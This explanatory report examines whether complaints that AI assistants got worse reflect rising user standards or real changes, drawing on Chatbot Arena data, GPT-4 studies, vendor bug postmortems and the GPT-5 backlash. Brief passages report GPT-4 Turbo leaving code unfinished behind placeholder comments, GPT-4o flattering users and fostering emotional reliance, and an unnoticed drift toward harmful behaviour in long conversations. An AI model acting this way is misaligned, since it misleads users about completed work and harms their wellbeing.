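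Suppose the rejection rate for pairs that include one model rises from 15% to 20%, while the rate for pairs without that model rises by 4 points. The correction subtracts those 4 points from the model's 5-point rise, leaving an increase of 1 point.

Chen and colleagues applied the correction to 18 models that had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced that average to 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

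This makes it unlikely that the models had each deteriorated for separate reasons, but it does not show that the voters had changed. If visitors had asked every model harder questions, or a new page design had led to more "both are bad" votes, the correction would have removed those effects too. It can therefore make ratings from different months more comparable even when the cause of the drift is unknown. Rating the same prompts and answers again, as with anchor items, would also rule out a change in the questions.

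The correction is not always desirable. If people really need more from an assistant than they did a year ago, an adjusted rating would hide that an old model no longer meets their needs. Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms publish both the raw and the adjusted figures.

### Whether the questions became harder

The main alternative explanation is that visitors asked harder questions as they learned what assistants could do. Harder questions could raise rejections for all models, among both returning voters and newcomers, even if nobody's standards had changed.

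The log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues relied on broad descriptions of the prompts. They adjusted for the prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven tags, such as whether it required specialist knowledge or problem solving. A single language model had assigned the tags to all prompts by the same criteria, so their meaning did not change over time. The adjustment reduced the rise only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Also adjusting for the prompt's length and whether the conversation had several turns reduced it to 1.57.

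Chen and colleagues also ran the analysis on selected parts of the data and with other adjustments. The rise remained in every case, though its size varied.

| Votes or comparison | Rise in rejections (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn only | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Both models are dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
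| Both models have published weights | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Both models have stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major page changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any page changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Last week of data left out | 1.56 | 0.17 |

The result for easy prompts is the best evidence that harder questions are not the full explanation. However, a prompt counted as "easy" if it had no tag for complexity, problem solving, code or mathematics, so the prompts in this group could still have become more demanding.

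Chen and colleagues also estimated that, on a common assumption, unrecorded differences between prompts would have to be 36 times as closely related to the trend as the recorded differences to explain it away. The assumption is that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes, compared with 2.0% for the recorded features. If a complete description could explain 10%, unrecorded differences would need to be only 2.7 times as closely related to the trend. The text of a prompt could plausibly reveal far more than a few tags. For example, a request for a ten-line script and a request for a complete program would get the same coding tag.

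Later data confirm that the questions on the site change. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, by LMArena, which took over the site, describes a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding in 2025. An apparent fall in another category was largely due to LMArena replacing the model that labelled the prompts. Chen and colleagues' tags all came from the same labeller, so their data don't have this problem.

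LMArena released about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025 with the full conversations, so researchers could compare similar questions more closely. However, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for this dataset, notes that different pairs of models almost never received the same prompt. The older log marks some prompts as recurring often, and rejections on these prompts rose by 1.61 points a month. But the standard error was 0.96, and the mix of recurring prompts may also have changed.

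### Changes to the models' settings and to the page

Changed settings could also have made a frozen model's answers worse. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of each model's answers, after allowing for the opposing model and the length and language of the prompt. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked had a stable answer length. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month, for example, while those from gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4.0%.

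These changes are a concern even if the models stayed the same, because the settings may have changed, or visitors may have asked questions that called for longer or shorter answers. When both models had stable answer lengths, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, about two thirds of the main estimate. The smaller figure could mean that changes in settings or questions contributed to the rise, but it also comes from different models and periods. Answer quality could also have changed while length stayed stable.

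The stable models include two versions of GPT-4 that were on the site for more than a year, and whose answer lengths changed by only about 0.1% a month. A change in settings is unlikely to explain the rise for these two unless it made answers worse without changing their length.

The voting page also changed during the period, with 56 updates to its public code, 11 of them major. The rejection rate did not jump more at the major updates than at arbitrary dates chosen for comparison, and the only two significant jumps were downward. Rejections also rose between updates, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how many updates Chen and colleagues accounted for. They knew when programmers changed the code, but visitors may have seen the new page on different dates.

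Around 7 August 2024, in the last week of the log, rejections of the same pairs suddenly rose by 8.7 points, and daily votes increased from about 5,808 to 7,511. This jump is harder to explain, because people's standards would not normally change so much in a day. Extra visitors could have caused it, but they cast less than a quarter of the new daily votes. If everyone else voted as before, the extra visitors would have had to reject both answers about 38 points more often than the others did.

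The August jump coincided with the arrival of a new version of ChatGPT on the site, which may have attracted different users or led people to ask different questions. Rejections also rose 5 points when GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, arrived in May 2024, but they fell slightly when another new leading model arrived in April. Without the last week, rejections still rise by 1.56 points a month, so the August jump does not account for the trend. But it shows that something other than a gradual change in standards could affect rejections a great deal.

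### Why visitors may have become stricter

Given these checks, harsher judging is the most likely explanation for much of the rise. The rise appears among returning voters and newcomers, on easy prompts, and for models with stable answer lengths. No measured change in prompts, settings or page design fully explains it. Harder questions are the strongest alternative explanation, and they could account for part of the rise even if visitors also became stricter.

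The reason for harsher judging is much less certain. Chen and colleagues think that voters adapted to better AI in general, but they had no data on what else the voters had used. The average strength of models on Arena rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so anything else that changed steadily over those months would fit the data about as well, such as chatbots becoming less of a novelty or people using them for more serious work.

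Because the site chose which models each visitor saw, Chen and colleagues could also test whether people became harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. They found no sign of this. For each 100-point increase in the strength of the better model in the previous comparison, rejections fell by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. Comparing each voter only with themselves gave a statistically significant fall of 0.25 points, so people were, if anything, slightly more lenient.

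This rules out a strong, immediate contrast effect, at least among people who voted more than once, but it doesn't show whether standards rise slowly with experience. Across months, rejections rose by 7.32 points for every 100-point increase in the models' average strength. If each comparison contributed a hundredth of that effect, rejections would rise by about 0.07 points, too little for the test to detect.

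Visitors could also have become harsher by reading more closely. The graduate students who checked facts for Chiang and colleagues preferred GPT-4-Turbo to a much weaker Llama model 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary visitors. If visitors had started to check answers as carefully as the students, the stronger model should have won more often. Its share of wins was flat in 2024, which is weak evidence that visitors raised their threshold rather than read more closely. But if visitors had become only slightly more careful, the change might have been too small to notice.

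Longer experience does not always make people stricter. On an online labour market that Chen and colleagues mention, average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work. Standards on Chatbot Arena may have risen instead because better alternatives kept appearing, but comparing two platforms is not enough to establish that.

### Arena votes since August 2024

Visitors who picked a winner in 2024 still chose the stronger model as often as before. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a Polish newspaper report on the study, mistakenly attributes to the researchers the view that users had stopped telling better answers from worse ones. No independent team appears to have repeated the study yet.

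More recent figures from the site suggest that visitors later rejected both answers less often. Peter Gostev of Arena (formerly LMArena) presented them in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). He counted only votes between the top 25 models, to exclude contests between weak ones. Visitors rejected both answers about 17% to 20% of the time until the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released the first of these, o1, and to about 9% in the latest data. For expert software questions, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

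These figures neither confirm nor contradict the earlier rise in strictness, because the models changed throughout. Gostev says that people's expectations and questions have shifted. Visitors may have kept raising their standards while the models improved even faster, or their standards may have levelled off. In either case, the platform-wide rejection rate could move away from 20%.

To find out which, researchers would need more votes on unchanged models. LMArena already fixes the score of one such model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1114 so that it can compare other models' scores over time. But the scores measure only relative strength, so they would not change if visitors became stricter about every model while still choosing the same winners.

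Some of the 2025 votes also come from a redesigned page that LMArena launched on 27 May. Visitors can now vote several times in one conversation, and the next two models receive an earlier answer as part of the discussion. Researchers extending the study would have to separate the effects of this design from any further change in voters' standards, for example by using only the first vote in each conversation.

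## Complaints that an assistant has got worse

Chatbot Arena's visitors judged models more harshly over time even though the models had not changed. But most people use products that developers keep updating, so they may be right when they say that an assistant has got worse. In 2025, Anthropic traced complaints about its assistant, Claude, to faults on its servers. In earlier episodes, either researchers found that a model's behaviour had changed but not that it had lost any ability, or nobody established what had happened. Rising expectations may have contributed each time, but nobody measured them, so there is no reason to treat them as the default explanation.

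### GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within months some users were calling it "lazier" and "dumber". One developer compared the change to a Ferrari suddenly turning into an old pickup truck. Business Insider reported complaints about weaker logic, trouble following instructions and brackets missing from code.

OpenAI denied that GPT-4 had got worse. Peter Welinder, its vice president of product, wrote that each new version was smarter than the last, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*. He attributed the complaints to heavier use, saying that people who use a model more start to notice problems they had missed. He also asked users for examples of answers that had got worse.

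In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same prompts to the frozen March and June versions of GPT-4. They scored most of the tasks automatically, so a change in users' standards could not have affected those results.

Their most widely reported finding was that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in the first version of the paper, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) also tested 500 composite numbers, and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". A model that calls every number composite will fail a test made up only of primes but get full marks on one made up only of composites.

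In a revised version of the paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the model on 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called nearly every number composite, and always answering "composite" would have scored 50%. The March score is harder to dismiss, because always answering "prime" would also have scored only 50%.

The choice of composite numbers may explain much of this disagreement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those are even or end in 5. A model that couldn't test whether a number is prime could still score about 84% by recognising these from the last digit and calling every other number prime. That matches the March score, though this could be a coincidence. The shortcut would not have worked in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because they left out numbers with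 a factor below 30.

The clearest change was in how GPT-4 responded when told to think step by step. Its answers to the prime-number questions averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, just enough for a "yes" or "no". Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's advantage depended on writing out the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version did not follow the instruction, but they argued that even the March version mostly listed possible factors without doing the division.

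The coding results show why it can be hard to say whether a model has got better or worse. On 50 easy programming exercises, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. The June version added formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the marks, they found that the share had instead risen from 52% to 70%. A person copying code from a chat window might have been pleased with the June version, while a developer whose program ran the answers automatically would have seen their program fail.

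Other tasks also gave mixed results:

| Task for GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Exact answers in a program that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Followed a request not to apologise or mention being an AI | 74.0% | 19.0% |

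An average can also hide changes that a particular user would notice. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8% of the questions could therefore have gone from right to wrong, partly offset by 4% that went the other way. Someone who relied on the answers that became wrong would have had good reason to complain.

Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked this for GPT-3.5, an older model, by asking each version the opinion-poll questions twice. The March version's answers differed between the two runs 2.8% of the time and the June version's 7.0% of the time, while 27% of answers differed between the March and June versions.

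### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through *fine-tuning*, which is much cheaper. Fine-tuning can stop a model from showing an ability in response to one prompt even though a slightly different prompt would still bring it out.

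That distinction matters less to users. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people learn how to prompt a model to get what they want, then have to prompt it differently when it changes. An update can therefore make an assistant less useful to an experienced user without making it less capable or changing the user's standards. A new user, with no old prompts to rewrite, might notice no problem.

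OpenAI soon gave a more qualified answer than Welinder's, saying in a July 2023 update to *Function calling and other API updates* that most of its measures had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse. The company kept the March version available to developers until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned.

Comparing the two frozen versions still can't show how many of the complaints were justified. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's service for developers, but many complaints were about ChatGPT, which could have had different settings. Some complaints may also have predated the June version, which OpenAI announced on 13 June. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in July that enthusiasts had been convinced of a decline for a couple of months.

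Welinder's explanation is plausible for the remaining complaints. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws once the novelty had worn off. He criticised OpenAI for not publishing notes on what it had changed. Such notes would have made it easier to tell the two explanations apart.

### The "lazy" reports of winter 2023–24

OpenAI introduced its GPT-4 Turbo model in November 2023. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was leaving work unfinished, often writing a comment such as "add logic here" instead of the code they had asked for. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that any laziness was unintentional. One user then asked whether this meant that expectations were rising.

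Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo, which many people had recently moved to from an older GPT-4, was lazier from the start. OpenAI said that only some prompts might be affected and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. If so, complaints could grow for weeks after the switch without any further change to the model.

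Another theory was that GPT-4 Turbo had learned from human writing to do less work in December. ChatGPT's standing instructions included the date, so the same model could receive a different prompt each day. A user named Rob Lynch gave the model the same coding task 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December one. According to Willison, the average answer length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. Lynch calculated that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

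The AI researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce the result with a sample of 240, according to Science Times (2023). If he had 240 answers for each date, he should have had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as Lynch's. Even if the effect were real, answers that were 5% shorter would not explain why large pieces of code were missing.

Aider, an open-source program that uses language models to edit code, provided a more relevant test. Its developer gave GPT-4 Turbo and the June version of GPT-4 the same 89 tasks, each of which required moving a piece of code without leaving any of it out. The results appear in *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*:

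| Format for the edits | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's original format | 26% | 20% |
| Unified diffs, a standard way to show code changes | 59% | 61% |

GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse than its predecessor, the June version, in one format and slightly better in the other. The comparison favours GPT-4 Turbo because 28% of the tasks were too long for the June version to attempt. On the tasks it could attempt, the June version scored about 36% in one format and 82% in the other. Those tasks were shorter and probably easier, so these scores do not show which model was better. The format made a much larger difference than the choice of model, so a user could have found GPT-4 Turbo much better or worse depending on which code format their software requested.

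The test also shows that people used the word "lazy" loosely. In the original format, GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 of the 89 tasks but left comments in place of code in only 12, so most of its failures must have had another cause. With unified diffs, it left such comments in 4 tasks.

OpenAI had accepted that the model sometimes left tasks unfinished, and in January 2024 it released a new version intended to make this less common. In early February, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). But when Aider's developer tested the January model, it did worse than the November one with unified diffs and better in the original format, according to *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*. Neither OpenAI nor Aider published a comparison of the same model's answers in November and December, so it remains unclear whether anything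 got worse after 11 November.

### Faults at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

In August 2025, users of Claude began to report worse answers. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. When the complaints persisted, it investigated, and in September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company said that three separate bugs had made some answers worse, and that it never lowered quality because of demand or server load.

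One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers during this period. The other two bugs affected how the servers chose each word or part of a word. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

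These faults would have been easy to miss in an average. If the bug ruined half of the answers it affected, it would have raised the overall failure rate by only 0.4 percentage points when it affected 0.8% of requests. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. A few people could therefore have had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and both groups would have been describing their own experience accurately.

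Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and the tests mainly measured the final result. The users had better evidence than Anthropic, and it would have been wrong to attribute their complaints to rising expectations.

That autumn, OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent. It asked users for examples and published its findings as *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. It found several smaller problems rather than one large fault, along with changes in how people used the product.

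One of these problems arose when a conversation became too long and Codex replaced the earlier part with a summary. Repeated summaries could make its work less accurate, so people could get worse results as they used this feature more, even if the model had not changed. Another fault occasionally made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer. The investigation confirmed that some complaints had a real cause, but it did not show that these causes accounted for all of them.

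### How much a surge of complaints can show

The number of complaints is by itself weak evidence that an assistant has got worse. It rises when a product gains users, and one popular post can prompt many people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored. A developer should give a surge less weight if complaints often surge when nothing is wrong.

Suppose an assistant has a real fault in 20% of months, and complaints surge in 80% of those months but also in 30% of the others. After a surge, the probability of a fault is 40%, which is double the original 20% but still below 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should investigate a surge without assuming that users are right.

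Specific complaints are much more informative than general ones. Suppose that 20% of months have a fault, and that users report foreign characters in English answers in 20% of those months and 0.5% of the others. After such reports, the probability of a fault is about 91%. A general complaint that the assistant seems dumber could result from a server fault, harder tasks or a higher standard, but a higher standard would not put Thai characters into an answer. Users can make their complaints more useful by keeping the exact prompt, the date and an earlier answer for comparison.

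Two answers to the same prompt may differ by chance. To check whether the model has changed, a developer can run many saved prompts several times and have people score the old and new answers together without knowing their dates. This test would miss a fault that affects only some servers unless it used the same servers as the users. If the answers have not got worse on the prompts that people complain about, a change in what users ask or expect becomes more likely.

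A lack of complaints doesn't show that a model has stayed the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in two months under the same name in OpenAI's service for developers. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Few users would notice such a change from their own conversations.

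People may also complain about one assistant because they have used another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Among 170 active users, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Experience with another assistant may change the standard people apply, but people who switch may also differ in what they want. The survey asked each person only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's standard had changed.

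### New uses and a rising measure of satisfaction

Experienced users may also get worse answers because they ask for different things. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 300 people recruited through Prolific, with about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. Unlike most public collections of conversations, these histories let researchers follow the same people for years.

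These users asked about a wider range of topics over time. Karnam and colleagues measured this with an index that rises when a person covers more topics or divides their conversations more evenly among them. The index rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, as is common for this index, that is equivalent to going from fewer than three equally frequent topics to between five and six.

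The mix of topics changed too. The share of conversations about programming was 52% smaller with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share about mathematics was 36% smaller. The share about health was 33% larger, and the share involving roleplay nearly tripled. A user who once asked for a short program and now asks about a medical symptom may be harder to satisfy, even if the user's standard and the model stay the same. But some of the new requests may be easier to answer well, so a wider range of topics does not necessarily lead to more complaints.

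Users' choices are also difficult to separate from the model's influence. GPT-4o more often ended an answer by suggesting a next step. After its release, the share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A new model can therefore change the prompts as well as the answers, so a researcher who compares only similar prompts would miss part of an update's effect.

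The study has other limits. GPT-4o labelled the topics, and its labels matched human labels in only 70% of a small sample of conversations. Participants also needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded people who soon gave up on ChatGPT. Karnam and colleagues did not measure satisfaction, but they invited participants to donate their past ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Those ratings could help show whether the same person rated answers to similar requests more strictly over time.

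OpenAI estimated user satisfaction in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. An automated classifier labelled each interaction good, bad or unclear based on the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025.

This trend counts against the idea that ChatGPT's users were becoming less satisfied overall, but complaints about particular tasks could still be right. A fault that affects 1% of conversations could cause many complaints without reversing a general improvement. The measure can also miss the most disappointed users, who may close the window without leaving a message to classify. People may also thank a friendlier assistant more often even when its answers are no more accurate.

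Users' standards may have risen even though their satisfaction also rose, if the models improved faster than the standards did. The same explanation may apply to the later Chatbot Arena figures.

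## The replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5

Users who complained about GPT-4 or Claude often didn't know whether anything had changed, but in August 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 was replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Some users protested so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Yet when the data company Surge AI hid the models' names, its evaluators split almost evenly, with 48% preferring GPT-4o and 43% GPT-5.

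The protesters may have grown used to GPT-4o, or GPT-5 may have lacked something they wanted even before they used GPT-4o. A blind comparison by people who had never used GPT-4o would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody appears to have published one.

### From GPT-5's launch to GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI called the new model a significant leap in intelligence (*Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by 9to5Mac, GPT-5 became the default for all signed-in users and replaced GPT-4o and four other models. OpenAI also reported that, with web search, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

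With GPT-5, ChatGPT chose automatically between a quick answer and a slower one with more reasoning. This switcher malfunctioned at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, so some early complaints may have had a technical cause. Reddit's ChatGPT forum filled with complaints almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that users objected to being forced to use GPT-5, and that some said it had broken their workflows.

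OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style or adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI's updates changed the tone in different directions. Its *Model Release Notes* list an update on 22 January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, and another on 10 February that made its responses "more measured and grounded in tone".

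On 29 January, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). Users got 15 days' notice, compared with the 90 days OpenAI gave when it announced in May that it would retire another model, o3. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

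The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that OpenAI had brought the model back only for subscribers, so free users couldn't choose it. If 5% of users had access (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The figure also excludes anyone who had left ChatGPT over the change.

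Choosing GPT-4o also no longer guaranteed an answer from it. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected. People who valued GPT-4o for those conversations therefore had less reason to keep choosing it. Still, even several times 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would be a small minority.

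### What the protesters wrote

Users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6.3% expressed both.

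The instrumental group made up 13% of the posts, but the share about lost workflows was probably much smaller. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity and automation. Most of the group's 192 posts seem to have come from another code, "personal relevance", which covers feeling validated and understood. (The codebook also lists one-sided emotional bonds under the instrumental group, but 325 posts had that code, more than the group's total.) Some people may have mentioned their work without describing the kind of dependence that the productivity code required.

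Lai measured the lack of choice separately. A search for phrases such as "no option" and "forced" matched 72 posts, or 4.9%. Of these matches, 58% were correct, but the search found only about 12% of the posts that human coders had marked. These figures imply that the coders had marked an explicit loss of choice in about 340 posts, or 23%. The share was about 45% when vaguer remarks about a sudden change were included.

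Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Among posts with coercive words such as "forced", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts with weaker language or none. But only 31 posts used coercive words. The two word lists may also overlap, because Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercion and "consent" as an example of rights language. Lai says the lists were separate, but if one phrase could count as both, the method itself would produce part of the association.

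Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. About 40% of the posts that it could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could have up to two:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
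| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

The last category includes support with work and study, along with memory and personal ways of collaborating. In both studies, people wrote about tone and companionship more often than about practical work. The smaller differences in Wu's table are less reliable. One person recoded 200 posts, and their agreement with the majority of five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six reasons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

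Reddit posts also became more negative. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared posts from equal periods before and after each major release. After GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. Posts about OpenAI had been growing more negative for years, but at a long-run rate of only 0.116 points a week, so a 10.3-point rise would have taken about 89 weeks.

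The complaints that grew most were about removed features, forced upgrades, worse performance and inconsistent behaviour. Sentiment improved after GPT-5.1, mainly because people complained less. Users don't always react badly to new versions. After Anthropic released Claude 4, positive posts rose by 5.3 points and negative ones fell by 10.5.

### Four reasons to prefer the old model

Users may have acquired a taste for GPT-4o by using it. Someone who had talked to it for a year might have come to like its emojis and encouragement through the mere exposure effect. This would be a taste shift, and these users should still prefer GPT-4o's answers when the models' names are hidden. People who had never used GPT-4o should be less likely to choose its answers.

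People may also have used GPT-4o as the reference point for judging GPT-5. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose GPT-5 is 10 points better than GPT-4o on accuracy and 6 points worse on warmth, and a new user values a point of each equally. The new user prefers GPT-5 by 4 points. A GPT-4o user who counts losses double values the change at 10 − 12 = −2 and prefers the old model.

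If the same user had started with GPT-5, a switch to GPT-4o would bring a gain of 6 and a loss of 10. Because losses count double, the total would be 6 − 20 = −14. The user's preference therefore depends on which model came first, even though the user cares about accuracy and warmth as much as before. In a side-by-side vote, this could look like a change in taste. New users are not attached to GPT-4o, so they should weigh its advantages and disadvantages equally.

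None of these studies measured loss aversion. Protesters wrote more about what they had lost than about what GPT-5 did better, but people who post under #keep4o would do that even without loss aversion. Users received Claude 4 warmly, which is a reason to doubt that loss aversion turns people against every new version. Loss aversion may matter more when a release removes something that people notice, or when they can't go back to the old version.

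As with earlier updates to GPT-4, users may also have had to relearn how to prompt the model, even if GPT-5 was no worse. Lai quotes a user who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Under this explanation, newcomers should not prefer GPT-4o, because they have nothing to relearn. Experienced users might not prefer it either when judging answers to new questions, but they could still get worse results from their old prompts. OpenAI's statement that some subscribers needed more time fits this explanation, as would complaints that faded as people adjusted.

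Finally, GPT-5 may really have been worse at something that some users had always wanted. OpenAI intended at least part of the change, since Wu notes that the company described a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance, compared with GPT-4o, as an improvement. A person looking for a warm companion might have disliked GPT-5 in their first conversation. Other complaints concerned ability. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

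If GPT-5 was worse in these ways, newcomers who care about the same qualities should also choose GPT-4o. These newcomers may be a minority. If 30% of newcomers strongly prefer a warm style and the rest prefer a plain one, GPT-5 would easily win the vote, but the replacement would still be a loss for that 30%.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment supports reading the protest as grief and not as a rational assessment of lost capability. But a person can grieve for a familiar companion and also be right that its replacement is colder. The four explanations can all be true of the same person, although they predict different results in a blind test:

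| Explanation | People who never used GPT-4o | Experienced GPT-4o users |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired taste | No special liking for GPT-4o's style | Prefer GPT-4o, more strongly after longer use |
| Old model as reference point | Weigh gains and losses evenly | Give extra weight to what GPT-5 does worse |
| Cost of relearning | No preference due to habit | No preference on new questions, but a possible one on old prompts |
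| Real loss | Prefer GPT-4o if they value what it does better | Prefer GPT-4o for the same reason |

### Blind comparisons of the two models

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, ran its comparison after the backlash began. The 490 paid evaluators, all vetted by Surge AI, held 850 conversations. They wrote their own prompts on topics where personality matters, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual conversation, and left out science and advanced reasoning. Each prompt went to both models, which were labelled only A and B in random order.

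Surge AI's result is too weak to support its conclusion that evaluators clearly preferred GPT-4o. The model's 5-point lead corresponds to about 408 votes against 366, with the rest tied. If people liked the models equally and the votes were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a 1-point lead for GPT-5 to an 11-point lead for GPT-4o.

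The evaluators split almost evenly between the two models, but only 9% of comparisons were ties, and the written comments describe clear differences. Some evaluators found GPT-4o warmer and more natural, while others preferred GPT-5's more practical advice. They marked GPT-4o as having some problem with flattery 9% of the time, compared with 2% for GPT-5. Over half of each model's responses sounded robotic to them, though GPT-4o's did so less often.

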